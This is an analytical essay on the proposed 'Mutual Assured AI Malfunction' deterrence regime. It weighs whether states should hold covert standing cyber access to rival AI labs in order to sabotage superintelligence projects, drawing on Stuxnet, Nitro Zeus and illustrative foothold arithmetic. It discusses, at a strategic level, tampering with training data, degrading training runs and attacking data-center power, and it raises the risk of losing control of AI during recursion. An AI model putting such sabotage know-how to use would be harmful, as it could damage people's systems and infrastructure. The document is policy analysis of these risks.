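# Standing cyber access and the threat to sabotage rival superintelligence projects

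## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states. Rivals would preventively sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through artificial intelligence, and because every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They wrote mainly for national security policymakers, and critics began to respond within weeks.

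The proposal concerns situations in which a government learns that a rival's best laboratory is close to fully automating AI research. If the laboratory succeeds, the rival could within about a year pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The government can protest, speed up its own program, bomb the rival's data centers, or try to disable the project through the rival's computers. Of the options that would stop the project, a cyberattack looks the least dangerous. But it requires access to those computers, which hackers usually have to set up long before an attack.

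A foothold is a covert point of entry into a network that the intruder keeps open. A state has standing access when it maintains footholds in a rival's labs, data centers or suppliers in peacetime for use at short notice. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly leave open whether MAIM needs standing access and whether such access would make relations between the great powers calmer or more dangerous.

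### The terms

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to come, if it comes, through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy rather than helping human researchers. In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each world-class and working at 100 times human speed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why he thinks a small lead could become a very large one.

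In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. The red line is the act that triggers the response. Under MAIM, the main red line is an intelligence recursion.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gain. A good lock deters burglars by denial, and a prison sentence deters them by punishment. MAIM relies mostly on denial, because the saboteur threatens to wreck the project and, on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, threatens little else.

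If sabotage only destroys a project, it must be more reliable to deter an attempt at a more valuable prize, and the MAIM proposal puts the value of superintelligence very high. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence project costs 1 unit and would be worth 20 to the state that completed it. The attempt is worth making whenever its chance of surviving sabotage exceeds 1 in 20, so the saboteurs need a success rate above 95% to deter it. If failure also brought a penalty of 20 units, a success rate of about 48% would be enough.

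Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues raise a related objection: a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this objection and reply that they doubt any state would continue regardless of the consequences. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would push it toward less risky methods and make it spend heavily on defenses, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair answer, but it defends a more modest claim than the original, namely that the threat would usefully slow and steer a race rather than deter it.

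The distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks matters for how the world would judge an act of sabotage. A preemptive attack answers a danger that the attacker thinks is imminent, while a preventive attack stops a danger that may arise later. Many lawyers accept some right to preemptive attack, but far fewer accept a right to preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. Strictly, though, sabotaging a research project a year away from superintelligence is preventive, unless one accepts their further view that sole possession of superintelligence would be an imminent threat to every other state's existence.

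### The argument

The argument begins with the claim that superintelligence would give a state superhuman scientists and engineers, letting it develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks mentions AI that finds nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and research breakthroughs that produce a working missile defense. Either would take away rivals' ability to retaliate, which their safety now depends on.

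Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise that one state could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Wildeford's essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reduces the case for MAIM to four claims and lists this premise first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a few months' advantage into a lead that the other side could not close. Nobody has yet run a recursion, so their reply is a forecast, but governments routinely plan around such forecasts.

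The next premise is that the builder may lose control of what it builds. During a recursion, AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight, and some of the most cited researchers in the field think people might not stay in charge. The two premises form a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out. The project endangers the builder's rivals if the builder keeps control, and everyone if it doesn't. A government can therefore accept that a rival's project is dangerous even if it regards runaway AI as science fiction, or if it trusts the rival's intentions but not its engineering.

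In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise that a superintelligence had only peaceful uses would not reassure Russia. On this argument, rivals will not trust such promises and will act rather than wait to find out whether they are true. History only partly supports this. Saboteurs have targeted German, Iranian and North Korean weapons programs, but Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the states that attacked them. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what the United States or China would dare to do to the other.

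The proposal also depends on sabotage being able to work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can because data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most labs have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and greatly slow the developer.

Finally, if every state knows that its rivals have both the motive and the means for sabotage, each must assume that they will disable its project before it nears completion, so it holds back without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff the default regime. They prefer it to leaving AI alone, to a voluntary moratorium and to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They think such a project would alarm China and that no government could keep it secret.

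The proposal requires recursion to be fast enough to give its owner a decisive lead but slow enough for rivals to notice and respond, a tension the debate has not resolved. Abecassis suggests recursion might take days or weeks, in which case a red line drawn at recursion would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. The duration matters a great deal for access, because a state with two weeks could use only the access it already has, while two years would give it time to look for a way in after noticing the recursion.

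### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder lists hostile actions in order from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one for AI. They use the term "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project.

The escalation ladder starts with espionage. Intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building, where, and how far along it is. Espionage doesn't itself sabotage a project, but every later step depends on it, because a saboteur has to know what to hit and when. Hendrycks thinks spying on American companies is easy. He told Frazier and colleagues that a single unknown flaw in a company's internal messaging software would expose nearly everything that goes on there.

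Covert sabotage is the next step up. Insiders, willing or coerced, tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. The proposal's model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Secrecy is attractive because training large models often goes wrong on its own, so the victim may never be sure that anyone attacked it. But secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a rival that mistakes an attack for bad luck learns nothing about red lines.

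In an overt cyberattack, the attacker targets a data center's cooling or nearby power supply and accepts that the victim will notice the sabotage. A power plant that supplies a data center may also supply a city, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states build large data centers in remote places. Hendrycks compares this to the Cold War idea of aiming missiles at military bases rather than cities.

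Physical strikes on data centers come next. The paper includes them because some leaders would think a strike less bad than letting one state dominate or destroy the world, but it says they are probably unnecessary. Wider hostilities are at the top, where a state threatens things unrelated to AI or climbs escalation ladders that already exist between the two countries, including nuclear ones.

The proposal relies heavily on cyber options because a missile strike is a much larger escalation than even an overt cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper broadly sympathetic to deterrence, argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A working cyber option is supposed to keep leaders from having to decide whether to launch such an attack.

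### What the authors ask states to prepare

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to maintain MAIM by "expand[ing] the arsenal" of cyberattacks that can disable threatening AI projects, so that nobody has to resort to explosives. A table in their paper lists preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers among the "tame" technical problems. A tame problem has a clear statement and a clear test of success, so specialists can simply work on it, whereas a "wicked" problem has neither. The label suits writing attack software better than the rest of the job, which is a contest with an opponent. The attacker has to stay hidden inside a network that the opponent keeps changing, and has to convince the opponent that the threat is real.

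The proposal does not include standing access, which would require states to plant footholds in peacetime and keep them ready. A state could follow the proposal fully by building tools at home, testing them on copies of the target's equipment, and breaking in only when a crisis came.

Readers nevertheless infer, with good reason, that the proposal involves standing access. A state cannot tell when a recursion begins unless it watches the rival's labs continuously, largely from inside their networks, and it may have little time to act afterward. Hendrycks and his co-author Khoja also treat peacetime preparation as routine. They write that cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already its mandate. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks advises against trying to secure American labs against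 a superpower. He argues that this would take many years, drive away foreign-born staff, and make matters less stable. By wanting labs to stay open to a rival's intelligence services, he accepts most of what standing access involves, even though he doesn't use the term.

### Prediction and recommendation

The proposal combines a descriptive claim with a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten rival superintelligence projects, and sabotage them if necessary, whatever anyone advises. The normative claim is that states should preserve and refine this mutual vulnerability because the alternatives are worse.

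*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on its descriptive claim to answer accusations of warmongering, and the questions and answers attached to it deny that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities. Hendrycks likewise told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not mean China was already thinking this way. In the same conversation, however, he gave policy advice, saying it would make sense for the United States to improve its spying on foreign AI programs and to develop cyberattacks on data centers and the power plants around them, to make the deterrent more credible. The Center for AI Safety has also published a supporter's statement that policymakers must put the strategy into action.

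A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, who admired much of the paper, complained that it kept presenting what the authors wanted as bound to happen, seemingly to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has force because predicting an outcome and recommending it require different evidence. The prediction can be checked against what intelligence agencies and leaders do. The recommendation depends on whether mutual vulnerability lowers the chance of war or of a runaway AI, so it could be bad advice even if the prediction came true. For example, states will certainly go on stealing one another's secrets, but companies should still protect theirs.

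A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter relayed an objection to this prediction from the journalist Robert Wright. If the paper's logic is right, a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun sabotaging American AI projects. No such campaign was apparent when the reader wrote. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because good covert sabotage would not be apparent, and a rival that can steal the leader's work has less reason to wreck it.

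### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter who attacks first. MAD depends on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, for instance from submarines the attacker could not find. The retaliation comes after the attack it is meant to deter.

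Unlike retaliation under MAD, sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival succeeds, because afterwards there may be nothing left to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja use this point to answer critics who say MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and a reliable way to identify the attacker. They argue that it needs neither, because the prospect of losing the project discourages the builder regardless of who would be responsible. They also say MAIM has less to achieve than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for generations. MAIM only has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

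A preventive threat needs no second strike, but acting first requires a harder judgment than retaliation does. A government under nuclear attack knows that a red line has been crossed, whereas one considering a maiming attack has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's research program is about to succeed. It could attack a program that is not close to success, or fail to act against one that is. Critics see this as a source of instability. Standing access helps remedy the instability by improving the intelligence, but it may also make it worse.

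MAIM does resemble nuclear deterrence in relying on shared vulnerability. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. MAIM similarly discourages states from hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. Hendrycks treats the nuclear comparison as loose and puts as much weight on a comparison with power grids, which the great powers could attack but mostly leave alone.

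### Sabotage as a possible default

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) describes a similar scenario but starts from a very different position. Barnett and Scher expect superintelligence to end in human extinction unless states stop its development, and they favor an international off-switch. One of the four futures they examine is Threat of Sabotage, in which countries keep AI weak by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. They cite MAIM as a version of it and say the scenario "may be a default", though they are unsure how likely or stable it would be.

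They say stability would require states to be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development within the breakout time, which is the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If breakout takes six months and detection takes four, the saboteur has two months to act. Standing access could shorten both detection and response times. Inspections could also shorten detection time, while smaller stocks of computing hardware would lengthen breakout time.

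Barnett and Scher also find the security requirement odd, because labs must be secure enough to keep out thieves and terrorists but insecure enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. They ask whether slow-moving governments will have methods of sabotage ready in advance, and whether each use of a method would prompt repairs until none remained. One of their research questions is what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. The quoted phrase is a blunt but fairly accurate description of standing access.

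Barnett and Scher rate Threat of Sabotage, one of their four futures, as having a high risk of war, a moderate risk of losing control of AI, and a low risk of misuse by terrorists and similar actors. These ratings are their own judgments and are not based on measurements, and they prefer another policy. Still, even they, who badly want AI development to slow down, do not regard mutual sabotage as a safe way to slow it.

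A government deciding whether to keep standing access for this purpose would have to answer six questions, roughly in this order:

- Can it get inside early enough, and would sabotage from there stop the project for long?
- Will the rival believe a threat whose means have to stay secret?
- What will the rival conclude if it finds the intrusion?
- Will the holder feel pressed to strike before it loses the access?
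- If somebody does strike, how far up the ladder will the two sides go?
- Would inspections, a joint off-switch or some other posture do the job at less risk?

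## Gaining access in advance, and whether sabotage would work

Under MAIM, a government would need to cause a particular effect at a particular lab, at a moment set by the rival's progress. That is harder than the crude damage hackers can do almost anywhere. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces at ETH Zurich, compared the two tasks to stealing handbags in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. A thief who will take any bag from any parked car on a dark street needs only a hammer. Taking one particular bag from one particular car, at two in the afternoon while the car is moving, requires planning, inside knowledge and probably accomplices.

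### Why access takes time and does not last

Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, lists the usual stages of an attack. The attackers study the target (reconnaissance), enter its network (intrusion), gain the permissions of more trusted users (privilege escalation), and install the code that does the damage (the payload). They would probably enter an AI company through an office system, a contractor or an employee's account. From there, they would have to move undetected to the computers that train models or run a data center's cooling.

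They also have to learn how the target works. Writing code that damages physical equipment takes engineers as well as hackers, because a command that ruins one plant may do nothing in another. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, whose work Smeets cites, conclude that a precise attack needs detailed intelligence on the target's environment, especially when it targets physical assets. Planners then usually test the code on a mock-up. Operations can fail at any of these steps, and Smeets told Hear This Idea that they fail all the time.

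Such attacks take a long time to prepare. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*, published during the American campaign against Iran in March 2026, former American cyber officers and military lawyers said that access can take months or years to gain and then needs constant effort to keep. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, likewise says that Iranian networks were mapped and access was put in place in the months and years before the operation.

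Some governments' cyber commands can't lawfully do this work in peacetime. In the interview, Smeets gave the Dutch and German commands as examples. They need a parliamentary mandate to operate, which leaves them short of practice as well as access. A state in that position would have to rely on its intelligence services or go without access.

Intruders can also lose their access over time, because a software maker fixes the flaw that let them in, a security team finds them, or the target replaces the machine they were hiding on. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their power to do harm is so temporary. An artillery shell in a depot, by contrast, will probably still work in ten years. How long a cyberweapon stays effective depends on the flaw, the type of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender. Smeets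 thinks this short lifespan favors great powers and may explain why states use cyberweapons so much less than spying tools. AI companies are especially awkward targets because they keep buying new chips, opening new data centers and rewriting their training software, so code tailored to last year's machines may not work on this year's.

Other researchers think people exaggerate the fragility. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* disputes the idea that a cyberweapon works only once, because the attacker can strike again until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, analyzes the code and produces a fix. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, add that attackers can update their code remotely after a fix. Both points are fair, and they mean access can last longer. But attackers have to keep doing this work, and they need a connection that the defenders have not yet found. The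 former operators who spoke to Breaking Defense said that breaking something almost certainly ends the attacker's ability to hit that target again, and also ends the flow of intelligence from it.

The upkeep grows with the number of targets. Smeets observes that a state that wants to hit whatever an opponent is using needs a separate capability for each possibility, whereas a state that only wants to hurt the opponent can attack the same power grid every time. MAIM mostly requires the first, more expensive approach, because a state must be able to sabotage whichever project is about to succeed.

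### Two programs against Iran

The clearest public example of access prepared for a contingency is an American plan code-named Nitro Zeus. The New York Times article *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) described the plan after the makers of the documentary *Zero Days* uncovered it. The plan originated in the George W. Bush administration and gained urgency in 2009 and 2010, when officials feared that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the war that followed. If that happened, Cyber Command was to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid.

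At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. Business Insider's *The US could have destroyed Iran's entire infrastructure* quotes an anonymous National Security Agency source in the film who put the cost at "hundreds of millions, maybe billions". The two figures may count different things, and nobody outside the government can tell which is closer. The agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, was responsible for breaking into a vast number of Iranian networks and maintaining access. Its implants could monitor the networks or, on the president's order, attack them. But war planners admitted that they had only a sketchy understanding of how Iran's networks were connected, and they warned that civilians could suffer badly.

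The Obama administration shelved Nitro Zeus once Iran had carried out its side of the 2015 nuclear deal. By then the effort was at least six years old, and the United States had never launched the attack. It is not publicly known whether the attack would have worked.

American intelligence agencies had a separate plan for Fordo, a uranium enrichment site deep inside a mountain. They meant to insert a computer worm that would destroy the electronics controlling the centrifuges, the machines that spin to enrich uranium. Work sped up in 2012 and 2013, as Iran filled the site with more than 3,000 centrifuges, and stopped when Iran slowed its enrichment during the talks. Mazzetti and Sanger could not establish how the agencies planned to get the worm inside. Even with implants all over Iran, the United States needed a separate weapon, and perhaps a separate way in, for the site it cared about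 most. A well-guarded AI lab would probably resemble Fordo more than a power grid.

The United States and Israel did use Stuxnet, which attacked the larger enrichment plant at Natanz. Smeets traces the program to 2006, when Bush was asking his advisers for a third option besides war and letting Iran get the bomb. The Americans and Israelis mapped the plant, built a replica of part of it, and tested their code on centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. One version interfered with valves and another with the centrifuges' speed. The operators repeatedly refined the code and made the breakdowns look random. Iran dismissed some of its own scientists as incompetent. Insiders apparently helped too. According to an article posted by Harvard's Belfer Center, the attackers had clearly recruited some of the plant's scientists and workers.

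The worm was exposed in 2010 after Israel, by some accounts, rushed out a version without proper testing. It had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which David Abecassis of MIRI puts at 11% of those it could have affected, implying that about 9,000 were vulnerable. The Belfer Center article estimates that the attack probably slowed the nuclear program by only a year or so. The sabotage operation had begun about four years before its exposure, so even the most admired operation of its kind took longer than the delay it probably caused.

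A year's delay would matter far more in a race between AI projects only months apart, but it would also be harder to achieve. Iran's engineers had little reason to suspect a computer attack, because almost nobody then knew that one could wreck centrifuges. Smeets told Hear This Idea that they would suspect it immediately today, and so would an AI company whose training run kept failing after a rival government had threatened it.

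### How often access would be live

A little arithmetic shows what the upkeep has to achieve. The figures here are invented, since no intelligence agency publishes real ones. Suppose that a foothold in an AI lab lasts 12 months on average and that the intruder then needs 6 months to gain another. If *L* is the average life of a foothold and *R* the time to regain it, the share of the time that access is live is

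*L* / (*L* + *R*) = 12 / (12 + 6) = 2/3.

Having access two thirds of the time might be enough for a single target. But a rival may have several labs close behind one another, so disabling the leader would only put the next lab in the lead. If the intruder has one foothold in each of five such labs, and the footholds are lost and regained independently, the intruder can reach all five at once only (2/3)⁵ of the time, or about 13%.

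Spare footholds make access much more reliable. If each lab has three independent footholds, saboteurs lose access to a lab only when all three are down, which happens (1/3)³ of the time, or about 4%. With this many footholds, they can reach all five labs about 83% of the time, still below the 95% success rate they needed in the earlier example of a project worth 20 times its cost. To pass 95%, they would need five footholds in each lab, 25 altogether, and sabotage that never failed.

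This calculation is weakest in its assumption that the footholds are independent. Intelligence services reuse tools, servers and people, so investigators who find one foothold learn what to look for. Suppose that finding any one of three footholds in a lab exposes the other two, and that the intruder needs six months to rebuild the set. With three footholds to find, the defenders make their first discovery after an average of 4 months instead of 12. The intruder then has access to the lab 4 / (4 + 6) of the time, or 40%, which is less than with a single foothold.

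| Illustrative arrangement | One lab reachable | All five reachable at once |
|---|---|---|
| One foothold in each lab | 67% | 13% |
| Three independent footholds in each lab | 96% | 83% |
| Three in each lab, where finding one exposes that lab's other two | 40% | 1% |

The intruder would do even worse if it used the same tools in all five labs and the labs shared what they learned. Defenders would find one of the 15 footholds about every 24 days, and the intruder would then lose access to all five labs for the next six months. Redundancy helps only if each foothold has its own tools and its own way in. That is expensive, which helps explain why Nitro Zeus took so many people.

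### How exposed the labs are

Public information about AI labs in 2026 is almost entirely about American companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the government was doing too little to protect these companies from foreign spies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the leading models. H. R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said that American counterintelligence had lagged well behind the threat. The White House had told security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one for quantum research.

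David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, went into more detail in separate testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He points out that lab employees travel, change jobs and work with contractors and cloud providers, which gives intruders places to start. He cites Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. Feith and the other witnesses argued for more counterintelligence work and talked mainly about theft. An employee who can copy documents cannot necessarily stop a training run, but many of the early steps in theft and sabotage are the same, and *Superintelligence Strategy* explicitly includes insiders among its possible saboteurs.

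Access through suppliers may last longer. Feith worries about the power equipment, servers and networking gear in American data centers, much of which comes through supply chains with Chinese links. During a commercial dispute in 2024, Deye, a Chinese maker of inverters (devices that convert electric current), remotely disabled equipment it had sold abroad. A manufacturer's own remote connection doesn't depend on an undiscovered flaw, so an ordinary software fix may not close it. The owner has to notice the connection and cut it, or replace the machine.

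Access to a data center's electricity supply would not necessarily let an attacker stop the work inside, however. Feith describes a transmission fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, after which about 3,800 megawatts of data-center demand moved rapidly from the grid to backup generation. The shift caused swings in voltage and frequency from Virginia to Chicago, though no blackout. Feith presents this as a warning about the grid, but it also shows a difficulty for saboteurs, because the data centers had their own power. An attack on a nearby power plant would have to outlast their generators, and in the meantime it might cut off other customers in the area.

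Little comparable is public about Chinese labs. One should be careful, then, about assuming that the vulnerability is mutual.

### AI that finds software flaws

AI can now do some of the work of both intruders and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

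Projects like Glasswing shorten the life of a foothold. Defenders close flaws that might otherwise have stayed open for years, including some that a foreign service was using or saving for later. If that service has the same ability to find flaws, it can also find replacements faster. In the example's terms, both *L* and *R* fall, and the share of time that access is live depends on which falls faster. If AI halves both, a foothold lasts 6 months and takes 3 to regain, so access is still live two thirds of the time. But the intruder has to break in twice as often, which doubles the occasions for a diplomatic incident.

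Changes that affect the life of a foothold and the time needed to regain it unequally matter much more. Suppose again that there are three independent footholds in each of five labs, but the average life of a foothold falls to 3 months. If regaining one still takes 6 months, all five labs are reachable at once only about 17% of the time. If it takes one month, the figure is about 92%. So we can't tell whether AI makes standing access easier or harder from its effect on the life of footholds alone, without knowing how it changes the time needed to regain them.

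The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026 and found that the ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer to whether it favors attackers or defenders. Sutton (2026), in testimony for the House Armed Services Committee, called AI a force multiplier for the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations, and urged the United States to use it before its adversaries pulled ahead.

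The AI labs that a saboteur would most want to enter have the best models for finding security flaws, sometimes months before anyone else. Most targets lack this advantage, and these general assessments tend to leave it out. If the labs use those models to check their own networks, a foreign service with weaker models may lose footholds faster than it can gain new ones. That would favor the leader in the race, against whom the threat is supposed to work. This depends on the labs making the effort, though, and Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most of them as remarkably lax in September 2025.

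Faster entry could also make standing access less necessary. A service that could get into a lab in two weeks might wait until it saw signs of an intelligence recursion, instead of keeping hidden footholds for years. It would still have to learn how the lab's systems worked and prepare an attack that would do serious damage. Finding a flaw quickly would not by itself accomplish either task, and some of the knowledge may be available only from inside.

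### Delay or denial

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, doubts that a saboteur who used live access would achieve more than a delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies along the way. If an attacker corrupts the training, the developers can resume from the last good copy. They lose the work done since that copy, plus the time it takes to find out what went wrong and clean up. An attack they notice in a day may set them back little more than a day, but one they miss for two months could set them back two months or more. The most damaging attack of this kind is therefore one that stays secret, and a secret attack is a poor way to warn anyone.

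Attacks on hardware have difficulty reaching enough machines. Stuxnet targeted one plant with many similar machines, yet it seems to have damaged only about a ninth of them. An AI project may use computers in several places, run by different organizations and with different equipment. Abecassis expects the operators to spot an attack and stop it, if necessary by turning off the power, before it reaches most of the computers. Suppose a project needs 12 months and permanently loses 11% of its computing power at the start. If its speed depends only on computing power, it will finish about six weeks late.

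That estimate may be too low. Most of the centrifuges survived Stuxnet, but it still set Iran back about a year, probably because the plant's engineers spent so long hunting for faults that weren't there. A lab that no longer trusts its machines may stop work on all of them while it checks. However, an attacker can't easily plan for such confusion, and a lab that has prepared for sabotage will recover sooner.

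Smeets describes a dilemma for anyone using cyberattacks as leverage, and it applies here too. Damage confined to computers may be too slight to matter to the victim, but damage that goes beyond them is hard to undo. A saboteur who wants to stop a superintelligence project for years therefore has to attack hardware, buildings or power, which takes the most preparation and is the most likely to hurt bystanders.

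In Peter Wildeford's article, he and Oscar Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center, or move the training to another one in the meantime. They also expect AI development to depend less on any single site as developers learn to spread training over many locations. A determined government could also put data centers underground or in other places that are hard to attack. A commenter on the article concedes that such changes would weaken the threat, but suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing concentrated. However, a state that is racing has an incentive to disperse its computing.

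A cyberattack can leave its victim stronger, as one did in Ukraine. At the start of its 2022 invasion, Russia attacked Viasat, the satellite network that Ukraine's government and forces used for long-range communications. A former operator told Breaking Defense that the attack caused havoc for a short time, but deprived Russia of a valuable source of intelligence and forced Ukraine to modernize by moving to Starlink, which was faster, cheaper and closed to Russian spies. An AI lab that survives a clumsy attack would probably spend the following months improving its security too.

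Abecassis also watched two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acting for the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly, and the arrangement was stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this an obviously limited sample. The people who design such games decide how well sabotage works in them, so the exercises are better evidence of what informed people find plausible than of what would happen.

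Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop a rival, as long as it delays the project, raises its costs and steers it away from an intelligence recursion. On this view, Abecassis's tabletop exercises look rather encouraging, since a stable, slower race is much of what the proposal's defenders want.

Whether delay is enough depends partly on how often the saboteur can repeat it. Let each successful attack cost the rival *D* months, and let the saboteur need *R* months to prepare the next one. As long as *D* is smaller than *R*, the rival keeps a fraction 1 − *D*/*R* of its normal speed. With a two-month setback every six months, a 12-month project takes 18. To halt the project altogether, each attack must cost at least as much time as the saboteur needs to get ready again. Separate footholds would allow more frequent attacks, but every attack also starts a search for the others.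 (The figures are again invented.)

Whether sabotage works also depends on what the saboteur does with the time it gains. A six-month delay removes the rival's lead if the saboteur's own project is six months behind. If the saboteur has no serious project, the delay only postpones the danger, unless it can steal the model through the same access. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. For people who mainly fear losing control of AI, delaying every project is useful if somebody uses the time to work on safety or negotiate an agreement.

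Spending on security slows a rival's research, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it also makes the rival harder to sabotage, which weakens the argument from added cost. The rival closes footholds sooner and the attacker takes longer to replace them, so the threat that prompted the spending becomes less effective. MAIM's advice against heavy hardening won't help, because a state racing for superintelligence whatever the consequences is unlikely to follow it.

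Abecassis concludes that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat will probably need to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would be a more dangerous kind of threat than the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out to defend.

### Threats that need no standing access

Some of the strongest parts of the threat don't depend on hacking. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a government can find and attack them without a foothold in their networks. Iran has already hit some. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's Cyber Warriors Take Centre Stage in Iran Operation* (2026) reported in March that drones had struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site, in Bahrain. These were wartime strikes on commercial facilities, and they show only that such buildings are exposed. A peacetime strike on an American or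 Chinese lab would be a far graver act. Abecassis adds that missiles and drones have the same problem as computer worms, because the attacker has to hit enough sites to matter.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could also block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. The United States and its allies already restrict China's access openly, through export controls. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, may produce only about one or two percent as much advanced computing capacity this year as the United States. The controls have slowed China for years, and Chinese AI companies regularly name the shortage of chips among their greatest constraints, but they continue to build models.

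Cutting off new chips doesn't affect those already running, so it could not interrupt a recursion that had begun. It would matter more after an attack, because a state that has lost a data center can rebuild it quickly only if it can buy the hardware. A chip blockade could turn a setback of a few months into one of years, and it doesn't require a foothold either. A government that gave up standing access could therefore still threaten lasting damage, but it would have to do so openly, and it would need another way to learn when a rival's project was close to success.

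## Whether a threat that depends on secrecy can be believed

A government that keeps standing access to a rival's systems will find it hard to use that access as a threat. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that knows about the access can shut it off.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) concludes that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning" because they depend on deception. A warning detailed enough to convince the target also reveals what to fix, while a vague warning looks just like a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering it. Nuclear missiles, by contrast, can be shown openly. Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph their bases. They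 lost little by doing so, because an enemy who knows all about a missile still can't reliably stop it.

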